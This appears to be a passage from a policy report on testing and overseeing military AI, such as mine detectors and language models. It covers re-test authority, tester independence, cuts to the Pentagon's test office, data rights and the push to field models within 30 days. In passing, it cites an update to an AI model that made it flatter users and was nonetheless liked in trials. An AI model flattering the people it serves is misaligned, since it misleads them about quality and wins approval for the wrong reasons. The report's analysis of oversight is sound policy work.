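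| Calling a re-test | The test agency, using triggers fixed before fielding | The programme manager would have to pay for the re-test and explain the delay |
| Approving an update | The programme manager, once the test agency confirms that it passed | The manager can weigh the update against cost and training, but can't overrule a failure |
| Ordering a reversion | The local commander for one unit, the programme manager for the fleet | A patrol can't wait for a committee |
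| Answering for expired evidence | One named senior official | If nobody in particular is responsible, crews will carry on using the detector after its results lapse |

Deciding when to re-test a system is the hardest job to assign. A programme manager who has to pay for re-tests will probably order too few, while a test agency spending somebody else's money may order too many. Fixed triggers for re-testing cover the cases that people foresaw. For other cases, the Army could give the agency its own budget for a few extra re-tests a year, so that it has to choose the most worrying cases.

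Local reversion has a drawback too, because it can leave a fleet with two versions in use. If one commander goes back to version 7 and the next keeps version 8, anyone reading the logs needs to know which vehicle had which version.

### An official with enough authority

A 2023 National Academies study found that nobody in the Air Force below the Secretary and the service chiefs had enough authority to change how the whole service tests AI. A year earlier, the Air Force had made the commander of the 96th Operations Group its chief of AI test and operations, in addition to that officer's existing job. The study committee welcomed the appointment but thought the post too weak. It recommended appointing a general or senior civilian with experience in both AI and testing, who would report to the Secretary, have funding and staff, and set out each organisation's responsibilities.

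The committee cited the Air Force as a precedent. After a 2015 study urged the service to put one person in charge of experimentation, its chief of staff chose General Ellen Pawlikowski, who set up a planning group that was still active in 2023. This is decent evidence that a powerful sponsor can get a new organisation started, but weaker evidence about whether that organisation's verdicts would be sound.

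The committee called the official a "champion". The champion would also direct the red teams, which attack a system as an enemy would. The committee wanted these teams to be independent but also an integral part of testing. But if superiors judged the champion by how quickly AI reached the squadrons, the champion would have a reason to play down a red team's worst findings. The official who is responsible for expired evidence should therefore have no delivery targets.

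### Why the existing organisations fit badly

*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the difficulty to the separation between the companies that build AI systems and the government bodies that test them. Testers also work at different levels of realism, so programmes struggle to combine their findings. Developers produce much evidence while training a model, but it is typically proprietary and the Pentagon doesn't get it. The Pentagon may hold mission data that would improve the model but consider it too sensitive to share.

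In the mine detector example, the company might know that version 8 was the best of 40 candidates and that most of the others failed on gravel, but the Army's testers would see only version 8. The Army might know which mines patrols had found last month, while the company was still training the detector on mines found last year.

Another problem is that Air Force testing traditionally ends at full operational capability, after which a test team has little reason to stay together. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI in its major programmes. The few examples they knew of, such as Project Maven, which picks out objects in drone video, had added AI to equipment already in the field.

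The users remain with the equipment, but their job is to fight rather than to take measurements. Many commercial retraining systems rely on a fast, constant connection to a data centre, which a forward unit may not have in a crisis. The National Academies concluded that such units would probably need their own computers and trained people to retrain and re-test models, and would eventually have to send their versions back to a central system.

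Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has similarly suggested that a unit might have its own qualified AI tester, who would wear a special patch as graduates of elite flying schools do. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he doubted that every update could go back to a central test facility "in the heat of war".

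These testers would be hard to find. Several speakers told the National Academies' committee that the Air Force had no record of how many of its people had AI skills, let alone experience testing AI. The committee expected demand for trained testers to exceed supply for the next five years. It suggested a survey, transfers of qualified people into testing, and a common course followed by specialist training.

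Even a well-trained unit tester would work for a commander who wants the detectors on the road. That matters little when the tester is burying dummy mines, checking logs or recommending a reversion, but a great deal if the tester can approve a version that the unit retrained itself. The Army could allow such approvals only when the unit was cut off, and have the test agency check the version as soon as the connection returned.

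Units have ways to request urgent changes. For example, Air Force units can request emergency reprogramming of their electronic warfare equipment, which detects and jams enemy signals. The National Academies suggested studying this and similar procedures before designing one for AI models. The new procedure would also have to cover the data needed for retraining and how much testing to do afterwards.

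### Finding faults early or judging them independently

The National Academies concluded that AI requires "radically deeper continuous technical integration" among designers, testers and users than traditional testing does. An experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, shows why. Its AI pilot easily beat a human in simulated dogfights, so the agency tried the program in a real aircraft, with an experienced test pilot aboard who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described the experiment at the event where Shanahan spoke, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He said the test pilots immediately shut the program down when it tried many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers in simulation. A test pilot who had watched the simulations might have warned the developers months earlier.

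Project Maven went further and brought users into the decision to accept a model. It had no formal performance requirements for its AI models. Its test team set measures for each algorithm, tested the models in a laboratory and in flight, and explained the results in terms that analysts could use. Users and the Maven team then agreed on whether a model performed well enough compared with the existing non-AI methods. They did the same for each update. The National Academies consider this approach a good example for other programmes, though they acknowledge that it can produce vague specifications and contracts that don't match what users need.

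If people decide what is adequate after seeing the results, they can accept a slightly worse model each time, a weakness that matters more for a learning system. The Maven team had worked hard on the models and the users had been waiting for them, so neither group was well placed to reject them.

A tester who helps build a system can lose independence without being dishonest. Suppose a tester notices that the mine detector does badly in wet clay and suggests a new way to filter the radar signal, which the engineers adopt. Six months later, the same tester has to judge the filter, and will probably look hardest at the kinds of failure that prompted it. Defenders of separate testing can also cite the Sergeant York gun, whose contractor helped run its reliability tests.

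An example with invented figures shows what each group of testers contributes. Suppose a new detector has 100 faults. Testers who work with the designers find 70 of them early, when they are cheap to fix. Separate evaluators then test the finished product and find 80 percent of the remaining 30, which leaves six. If the first group also did the final evaluation, it might find only 20 percent of the faults it had already overlooked, which would leave 24. If the Army used only the separate evaluators, they would find 80 faults late and miss 20. The real advantage of using both groups is probably smaller, because the faults missed in the first search tend to be the hardest to find.

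### Shared data, separate verdicts

The usual compromise is to share the data and the test events but keep the evaluation separate. Seif and colleagues support the sharing, and want programmes to treat all their tests, models and simulations as one "body of evidence" that grows throughout a system's life. Developers who won't release raw data could at least provide summaries. In the paper's example, software looks for people and vehicles in drone video. A map of its mistakes shows that most occur near the edges of the picture, so government testers can concentrate there without seeing the company's training data.

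A similar map for the mine detector might show that it misses mines at the edge of the radar's sweep. But the developer chooses what to summarise, and a map that combined all soils could hide the detector's poor results in clay. The evaluators should therefore be able to check the summary against the raw records of, say, 50 trials that they pick at random. The contract would have to give them that right.

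Working together is harder when the two sides disagree about a result. Suppose that, in a shared exercise, the detector misses six of 60 dummy mines. The company's engineers trace four of the misses to a loose antenna cable and want to leave those trials out, which would lower the miss rate from 10 percent (6 out of 60) to under 4 percent (2 out of 56). A developmental tester would find this reasonable because the loose cable was not a fault in the model, but an operational tester would want to count the misses because cables also come loose on patrol.

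A joint team would feel pressure to agree on one figure. Separate evaluators can use the engineers' explanation and still count the misses, especially if they wrote the scoring rules before the exercise. So the compromise works fairly well here. Both groups learn from the same 60 drives, and the Army doesn't have to pay for another 60. The law already stops a major weapon's contractor from scoring the weapon's operational test, but it doesn't stop government testers from growing too attached to a design. The Army could reduce that risk by not letting the people who advised the designers write the verdict, and by moving evaluators between programmes every few years.

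The compromise also requires two groups of qualified people at every stage, for as long as the system is in service, and the Pentagon has been cutting one of those groups.

### Fewer people at the centre

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the Pentagon's operational test office. Figures from GAO show how many civilian posts each part of the office was authorised to have:

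| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Some accounts of the audit give a larger starting figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled. On either count, the order left 30. Since then, cyber assessment has recovered almost all its posts, while the land warfare team, which would naturally oversee a mine detector, has about a quarter of its posts.

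The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the government watchdog POGO, counts 99 programmes removed, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle.

The staff cuts explain at most some of the removals. According to Scanlon, GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or been cancelled, and in some cases the office had decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Only that last group could plausibly reflect a shortage of staff, and the published figures don't show how large it was.

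The shorter list of programmes did not make up for the lost posts. In the four warfare teams, the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about four to about six. This measure is rough because it leaves out military staff and contractors and counts a rifle programme the same as an aircraft carrier programme.

Hegseth gave efficiency as the reason. According to Breaking Defense, the order described some of the office's work as "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons, and put the savings at $300 million a year. That is about $3 million for each of the 96 posts removed, so most of the savings must have been expected from something other than salaries, such as the contractor support that the order also ended. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Warren's office asked which analysis had produced the figure and complained that the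 Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

Hegseth later made a broader argument for speed, promising in November 2025 to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", as Scanlon reports. This meant the Pentagon would accept more mistakes in buying weapons so that troops would not have to fight without them. The argument is serious when the old equipment is bad. A patrol with no detector might be glad to have one that had passed only half its tests. But mistakes in buying can also create operational risk, as when a detector misses plastic mines.

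### What the auditors found

In June 2026 GAO reported that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Its action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They mentioned electronic warfare as one gap in expertise. Some had also lost access to secure rooms for work on classified programmes.

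The auditors found a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. The lack of a case is weak evidence against the risk, because an office that examines fewer weapons will document fewer faults. Much of the auditors' evidence came from action officers, who had watched colleagues lose their jobs and may have disliked the change for that reason. But they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to check.

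The office relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses to manage its store of test results. When the reorganisation stopped work on the support contract, action officers lost access to the results for about two months. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should have its own data store. For a detector with monthly releases, a similar gap would mean approving two updates without old results for comparison. Testers could also lose access to a withheld test set if only a contractor can open it.

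The order also abolished the office's deputy director posts, and action officers took on the deputies' duties alongside their own. The deputies had ranked roughly with two-star generals, and GAO found that this had helped the office to be heard. Rank matters in the less formal parts of continuous assessment. For example, a mid-level civilian would find it harder than a senior one to tell a general that the evidence for a popular system is out of date.

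Responsible AI is the Pentagon's term for its efforts to make AI lawful, safe and trustworthy. A separate central office writes guidance on it, and the services and agencies apply that guidance with their own people, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. By February 2026 the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials thought it unlikely to fill the others while it was being restructured. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by then, and the true number was probably higher.

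The auditors also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know whether there would be any. Four had not identified the system's operational risks. A council where they could have discussed such problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Ten cases are too few to describe the whole Pentagon, as GAO acknowledged, and the answers date from summer 2025. Still, the three "don't know" answers are worrying because they suggest that nobody was responsible for monitoring those systems.

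### Could a small central office be enough?

Jones supports the reorganisation, arguing that the test office had grown well beyond its legal duties and that its methods suited slow programmes. Developers complained of long waits, unclear standards of evidence and demands for new tests late in a project. Jones would let the services and programme offices design and combine their own tests. A small central office would then check whether the data were sufficient and what risks remained. The Senate's proposed pathway for software was similar. It would have ended the office's power to approve test plans in advance, but guaranteed it access to test data, which the government would own.

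The evidence that the office slowed programmes down is weak. Jones acknowledges in a footnote that a 2015 GAO study found significant disputes in fewer than 10 percent of programmes between 2010 and 2014. Most of these disputes had only modest effects on cost and schedule, and in the few serious ones GAO thought the office's concerns were valid. But those programmes rarely changed as often as AI software does, so the study doesn't show how the office would cope with monthly updates.

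The reformers have a good point on that question, because somebody closer to the programmes has to judge routine updates. Suppose that 40 of the 173 programmes released an update every month, and that each update took an action officer one week to review. The reviews would take 480 weeks of work a year, or about ten full-time people out of the 28 authorised in the warfare teams. Even the office of early 2025 would have struggled to do that. The central office could approve each programme's pass marks and re-test triggers once, much as the FDA approves a change plan, and let the service's test agency judge the individual versions.

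But this works only if the services have the people. Jones says success depends on investment in digital test equipment and a modern workforce, evaluation throughout a system's life, and open reporting of performance. These conditions looked poor in 2026. The letter from Warren's office refers to the services reducing their own test capabilities at the same time. GAO found in December 2025 that the policies for most weapons spending largely left out involving testers early. The action officers feared that the services would use the middle tier of rapid purchasing to avoid tests. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 for more oversight of such programmes, but by February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110.

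If the reformers are right, the lost central posts should reappear in the services' test agencies, filled by evaluators who do not report to programme managers. Programmes should also find more of their serious faults before fielding and fix them sooner. Comparing programmes that left the oversight list with those that stayed could help test these predictions, provided analysts exclude those that had finished testing or been cancelled.

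The central office could also check the services' verdicts. It could pick 60 approved updates at random from all the services and retest them on data that neither the developer nor the service had seen. If all 60 approvals proved correct, the 3/*n* rule would put the share of wrongly approved updates at no more than about 5 percent. Replaying recordings would make this practical, whereas a full trial of 300 drives for each update would take 18,000 drives. A small office could manage this, but it would need separate withheld data for each kind of system.

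The test office's annual reports are no longer public, so outsiders would have trouble following the results. Terrill reports that the lawmakers behind the letter want the reports made public again. The law still requires an unclassified version for Congress, but independent researchers can't easily compare how weapons performed before and after the cuts, and this is the comparison the reformers most need to come out in their favor.

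## What in military purchasing stands in the way?

Even a well-staffed test agency depends on decisions that buyers made years earlier. For example, if the contract for the mine detector gave the Army no right to the radar logs, the Army's evaluators could not find out why the detector missed a mine.

### Requirements that describe one day

A purchase begins with requirements for what the equipment must do. These usually include fixed thresholds, such as the Army's demand that each Stryker average 1,000 miles between serious failures. For the detector, a threshold might be finding 95 percent of buried metal mines. Testers can check such a number and lawyers can enforce it, but passing at delivery is little evidence of how later versions will perform. A detector that finds 95 percent at delivery has met the requirement, even if it finds only 80 percent after its second retraining.

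A fixed threshold can also lead the Army to choose the wrong design. Porter and colleagues warn that developers can raise performance on one task by over-optimising for it, which makes the system harder to upgrade or retrain. Suppose detector A finds 97 percent of mines but takes 13 weeks to retrain, while detector B finds 95 percent and takes two weeks. Once a year the enemy introduces a new type of mine, which then makes up half of those in the ground. Either detector finds only 60 percent of the new mines until engineers retrain it. A contest based on performance at delivery would choose A, although B would find about 94.3 percent of all mines over the year and A only about 92.4 percent.

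The Army could turn the retraining test that Porter and colleagues proposed into a requirement. For example, the supplier might have to deliver a retrained version within two weeks of receiving 500 scans of a new mine, without lowering the detection rate for old mines by more than two percentage points. If both versions really find 95 percent of old mines, testers would need about 1,500 recordings per version for an 80 percent chance of confirming that the drop is under two points. They would need fewer if both versions replayed the same recordings and mostly agreed. Testing with that many recordings is practical if the scans are stored, but driving over buried dummies 1,500 times would not be.

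*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that programme offices, testers and operators revise the measures together as the system and its missions change. This would help when patrols start encountering plastic mines, but a programme in trouble could use the same freedom to lower its standards. The Army could guard against that by fixing a minimum detection rate for each known type of mine and leaving the other measures open to revision.

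### AI that nobody declares

Testers can't plan for a learning system if they don't know they have one. Porter and colleagues report that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked purchasing programmes to identify themselves if they involved AI. None replied, although the Center's own count of such programmes was several hundred.

Some programme managers may not have declared AI because of budgetary or political worries, according to Porter and colleagues. A manager who declares it can expect more questions and perhaps more tests. People also disagree about what counts as AI, so some managers may have believed they had none. The Army, for example, might have bought its detector as a radar. If the supplier later replaced a hand-written rule for sorting echoes with a trained classifier, the programme office could easily file the change as a routine software update. Testers would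 then keep estimating performance in untested soils by interpolating between the soils they had tried, which is unsafe for a trained model.

A very broad definition would not solve this. Porter and colleagues count any system that makes decisions based on information about its surroundings. They acknowledge that this includes a simple pressure-activated landmine, which needs no new test methods. CNAS would list the characteristics that make a system hard to test or maintain, rather than rely on suppliers or programme offices to label it "AI". For the detector, a short questionnaire could cover whether any behaviour comes from training data, whether behaviour can change under the same version number, and whether engineers can predict results between tested conditions.

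CNAS also wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose their design techniques, so that testers and users don't encounter "hidden AI". But a supplier that bought its classifier from a subcontractor may not know which techniques were used. To address this, Courtney (2026), a Navy lieutenant, proposes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* to require an "AI bill of materials" with every model, including a list of all pre-trained components with their origins and licences.

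### Models and logs that stay with the supplier

Knowing that a system contains AI is of limited use if the supplier won't let anyone examine it. The programmes that Porter and colleagues had encountered by 2020 refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions and, to protect their algorithms, wouldn't let them attach measuring equipment. Testers therefore couldn't see how a system worked, even when its developer understood it well. Porter and colleagues thought this left testers to choose between testing every possible situation, which is impossible, and accepting an unknown risk.

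Manual 5000.101 now calls for access to data, but a manual can't give the Pentagon rights that a signed contract left with the supplier. Even a contract that grants rights may not be enough. The Department of Defense's *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions* states that the standard clauses on data rights do not oblige a supplier to deliver technical data or software. Unless the contract separately orders delivery, the Army could have the right to use radar logs but never receive them.

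The problem is older than AI. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) cites a 2006 GAO report on the C-17 transport aircraft. The Air Force wanted to be able to maintain the aircraft in government depots but had not acquired the necessary rights to technical data, and some subcontractors later declined to supply the data. GAO advised securing such rights early, when the Pentagon has the most bargaining power.

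In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to intellectual property in AI programmes. Trope counted nine references to retraining in its 15 pages, which suggests that the department understood how AI differs from a finished aircraft. In the guide, the Pentagon tells programmes that expect to retrain a model to plan how they will secure rights to the training data, the model's parameters and the supporting documents. But Trope points out that the guide does not specify who will do the retraining. A developer may refuse to let the Pentagon or a competitor retrain its model, or charge a large premium for permission. It may also worry about what the retrained model will do. A model bought to recognise vehicles in reconnaissance pictures could later help select targets, and the Pentagon may be unable to discuss such plans with a developer that has no security clearance.

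The Army does not need every right to test the detector properly:

| What the Army wants to do | What the contract must provide |
|---|---|
| Find out why version 7 missed a mine | Radar logs, the model's internal scores and permission to attach recording equipment |
| Compare versions 7 and 8 | Working copies of both on the Army's own computers |
| Check that test scans were not used in training | A record of the training data, or a way to search it |
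| Retrain the detector without the supplier | The parameters, training data and code, with a licence to change them |

The first three should be cheaper than the fourth, because the supplier could still sell its retraining services. The Army could insist on the first three in every contract and buy full retraining rights only for equipment that must work when the supplier is unreachable or unwilling. Where the need is uncertain, the Department of Defense suggests a priced option, in which the Army would agree on a price for the extra rights while several companies were still competing, then decide years later whether to buy them.

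Buying AI as a service makes testing harder because the supplier runs the model on its own computers, and the Pentagon may have no direct access to it. The supplier can also withdraw an old version, as happened to most of the models in Facchini's study of start-up investments, and then nobody can repeat the original test.

A licence may also prevent one service from using what another has bought. Courtney notes that commercial licences can restrict a model to particular programmes, users or environments, and proposes a standard clause letting every part of the Pentagon use, modify, test and redeploy it. Such a clause would probably raise prices and drive away some bidders, as Courtney partly concedes. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) warned that Congress's defence bill would reduce the cost information suppliers must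 disclose. With less of this information, buyers would find it harder to judge whether a quoted price for data rights or retraining was fair.

Other government buyers have begun to write standard terms. Congress told the intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms on technical data rights but did not require them to use those terms, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, issued an AI clause around the end of September 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work.

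The proposed version would have barred suppliers from using government data to train their general commercial models, according to IPWatchdog's *From ‘Sneaky AI’ to ‘Ontology’, What IP Attorneys Need to Know* (2026). A similar military rule would protect secrets, but it would also require any model retrained on patrol data to be a separate government version. Evidence from the supplier's millions of other users would then be less useful for evaluating that version.

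### Paid once for passing once

The Army pays for the detector on acceptance and can rarely revisit that decision, which rewards the supplier for passing one test. This may even reward a design that is hard to retrain, because each later repair is a new job that only the original supplier can do.

The Army could hold back part of the price and pay it after later checks. Suppose the supplier earns $1 million every three months if the detector passes the crew's check described earlier, finding at least 18 of 20 dummy mines. The detector would pass 92 percent of the time if its true detection rate were still 95 percent, but only 21 percent of the time if the rate had slipped to 80 percent. On average the supplier would earn about $720,000 more each quarter by keeping the rate at 95 percent than by letting it slip to 80 percent, so it would have a reason to spend up to that amount each quarter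 to maintain the rate.

The scheme has two weaknesses. If the supplier knew which dummies would be used, it would train the detector for them, so the test agency would have to choose them in secret. The enemy may also cause a decline that the supplier could not have prevented, and a company facing that risk would charge more or refuse to bid. It would be fairer to make some of the payment depend on how quickly and how well the supplier retrains the detector after the Army reports a new mine.

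A monthly fee would also give the supplier a continuing interest in the product. But such contracts are usually for AI bought as a service, so the Army might improve the supplier's incentives but lose access to the model. It would need to write the testing rights into the service contract too.

### Two budgets for one job

Congress gives the Pentagon separate sums for development, for buying equipment, and for operations and maintenance. Programmes can't freely spend money meant for one purpose on another. The sums normally last two years for development, three for most purchases and one for operations.

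These categories suit a truck, which engineers design, a factory builds and mechanics repair. Retraining a mine detector does not fit them well. Restoring its old performance in wet clay looks like maintenance, while teaching it to find a new type of mine looks like development. One round of retraining may do both, and the re-test then has to cover both.

Imagine that a patrol finds the new mine in March. The programme has maintenance money left, but its lawyers decide that detecting this mine is a new capability, which needs development money. By March, the President has normally sent Congress the budget for the year starting that October. The programme's next regular request would therefore be for the year starting the following October, 19 months after the patrol found the mine. It can ask to transfer funds sooner, but this takes time and may fail.

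In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, recommended a single budget category for software. Congress let a small group of programmes try one, called Budget Activity 8, from fiscal 2021. These programmes could use the same money to develop, buy, deploy and maintain software, so managers no longer had to decide whether a change was a repair or an improvement.

The results gave Congress little basis for a decision. When the Pentagon asked to add more programmes for fiscal 2022, the committees that control spending wanted objective evidence from the existing ones first. A single category clearly removes the accounting problem, but that doesn't show the software became more dependable. A programme could use its new freedom to move money from re-testing to features. If Congress extended the idea to learning systems, it could require each programme to reserve a fixed share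 of its money for tests after fielding.

The Pentagon has also tried to loosen its own controls. The *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of the Department of War (a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025) puts "portfolio acquisition executives" in charge of groups of related programmes, with authority to move money and quickly adjust a system's features. An executive who oversaw both the detector and the vehicles that carry it could shift funds to an urgent re-test, but only within the limits Congress sets.

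### Thirty days from release to use

These obstacles matter more when a programme is rushed. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that made speed the main aim (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the Pentagon's chief AI office to arrange with suppliers to have their latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". He also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

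Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous because commercial AI improves so fast that troops with models "months or years old" could face an enemy with better ones. The strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that the Pentagon would now treat barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks".

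The existing process gives this argument some support. Before software can run on a military network, an official must authorise it, mainly on security grounds. Courtney reports that authorisation routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three military departments, and that the Army may need a second assessment before it can use the same model in the field. OpenAI's last two Astra models appeared 11 weeks apart. At that pace, the company would release one or two newer models while officials were still considering the first. The Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026 after "months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

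The mine detector shows what delay can cost. Suppose the present equipment misses 20 percent of mined routes and the new detector, if it is sound, misses 5 percent. A fleet that meets ten mined routes a week would miss about 20 more of them during a 13-week test than it would with the new detector. But the new detector might have a hidden flaw that makes it miss 50 percent. If *q* is the chance of such a flaw, the expected miss rate is

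5 + 45*q* percent

This is below 20 percent as long as *q* is less than one third. A commander who thought the chance of a flaw was one in five would do better, on average, to field the detector untested than to keep the old equipment.

The Army could also run a one-day trial on 20 routes with dummy mines and a pass mark of 18. Such a badly flawed detector would pass only about once in 5,000 attempts. The trial would miss a flaw that affected only mines unlike the dummies, so the Army would still need a staged release and later tests. But a short test removes much of the danger with very little delay, so speed is a poor reason to skip it.

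Thirty days may be enough to test some models. Suppose an office assistant handles 20 kinds of task, and testers check 300 answers for each at ten minutes an answer. That would take 1,000 hours, or about a month for six people. Finding six qualified people for every new model is difficult because testers are in short supply. A realistic field trial of a system that recommends targets would be much harder to arrange in thirty days, and the strategy doesn't set a longer limit for more dangerous uses.

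Parts of the strategy would help continuous assessment. Hegseth wants operators to try AI in the field and developers to get their feedback within days. He also wants systems built from parts that another company can replace without the main contractor's help. But the AI office is to judge its projects by how fast they deploy and how much people use them, as well as by their effect on missions. Heavy use is weak evidence that a system is dependable. For example, users in trials liked an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter people.

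### What the board can waive

The board can waive policy, including manual 5000.101's rules on withheld data, drift and re-test triggers, but not the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of the board's waivers, and public accounts of the board's work don't mention any testing rule it has waived. The board may have used its power sparingly or waived important tests in private. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy mentions no compensating controls for waivers. If the board excused version 8 of the detector from a field trial, for example, it could simply require engineers to keep sweeping routes by hand for the first month. It could also publish the number and type of its waivers without revealing which weapons they concerned.

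Courtney objects that the board deals with each obstacle only after a programme has run into it. The next programme may then have to ask for the same relief again. A permanent rule for similar cases would be quicker and easier to check.

### The reply to the case for speed

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the policies, workforce and equipment needed to evaluate what it now adopts. They argue that a 30-day limit undermines its own purpose, because when nobody has established how a model fails, troops learn to distrust it and stop using it.

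They also fear the opposite reaction, that a busy operator may too readily accept a language model's recommendation because it is fluent and gives exact coordinates. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. To show how unreliable such models can be, they cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but the wide range is a good reason to test a model on the task it will perform.

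Hegseth had given the strategy's seven leading projects six months to hold their first demonstrations. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed that July deadline and said nothing about the projects' status. This counts against the claim that removing barriers would quickly produce results, but it doesn't show that poor testing caused the delay, and some of the work may be secret.

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, repeated the demand to deploy new models within a month. It also made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum named no office to do this work and directed no money to it. A programme manager trying to meet the deadline would therefore have no designated office to ask for evidence of assurance.

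After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight in May. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Replacing one company's model with another's is a larger change than most retraining. Old tests of the surrounding software may still be useful, but how Claude ranks targets is very weak evidence of how a different model will rank them.

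### Matching the test to the risk

Courtney proposes a compromise between the 30-day rule and the full testing manual. A joint board would certify models for all the services, with three levels of scrutiny:

| Tier | Examples | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 1: low-risk office work | Chatbots, document summaries | Automated security scans and performance benchmarks within 72 hours |
| 2: support for missions | Intelligence aids, logistics, predicting breakdowns | A 15-day review by the receiving service, using the first service's evidence |
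| 3: safety-critical | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | The full process in manual 5000.101, with one joint approval |

The second tier addresses wasteful repeat testing. If the Air Force has certified a program that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy does not have to read the Air Force's evidence before using the program on ships' turbines, and may repeat every test. With a shared review, the Navy could concentrate on what differs at sea, such as salt and constant vibration. Its testers would also receive the AI bill of materials, which covers the training data, software components and security results.

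Two gaps remain for systems that change. A model approved in 72 hours to summarise office documents could soon be summarising intelligence reports for people who choose targets. Approval should therefore apply to a specific task, and a new task should require a new decision. The bill of materials also has no separate entry for prompts or stored memory, so an agent's behaviour could change without any change to its paperwork. Courtney proposes automatic drift detection, quarterly reviews of the leading projects and yearly updates to the evidence for every fielded system, but a detector with monthly releases would go through about 12 versions between yearly updates.

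The services may resist a joint board, as Courtney expects. Under the proposal, they would regain their authority if the board missed its deadlines during its first 18 months. The deadlines would discourage delay, but they would also give the board a reason to approve doubtful models just to meet them. Courtney offers no cost estimate.

The paper reports no trial of these tiers. The closest thing in operation is the Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026 to speed up the accreditation of suppliers' software. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army will soon use leading AI models to speed up the security tests. These tests resemble the automated scans in Courtney's first tier, though the two are unconnected. They check only security, so they could not show whether a detector finds plastic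 mines.

The Pentagon has made partial progress at best on the contract terms that CNAS recommended in March 2025. In an intellectual property guide published five months later, it urged programmes to plan for rights to models and data. But in April 2026 Courtney was still proposing that every AI contract require standard descriptions of the model and its data, which suggests that such disclosure was not yet routine.

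Congress has ordered some common rules. Its defence policy act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that many promote faster adoption, while others require standards and policies for its use. One provision creates a team from across the Pentagon to write a framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and test procedures. Courtney gives June 2027 as the date for the framework, 17 months after Hegseth ordered new models into use within 30 days.
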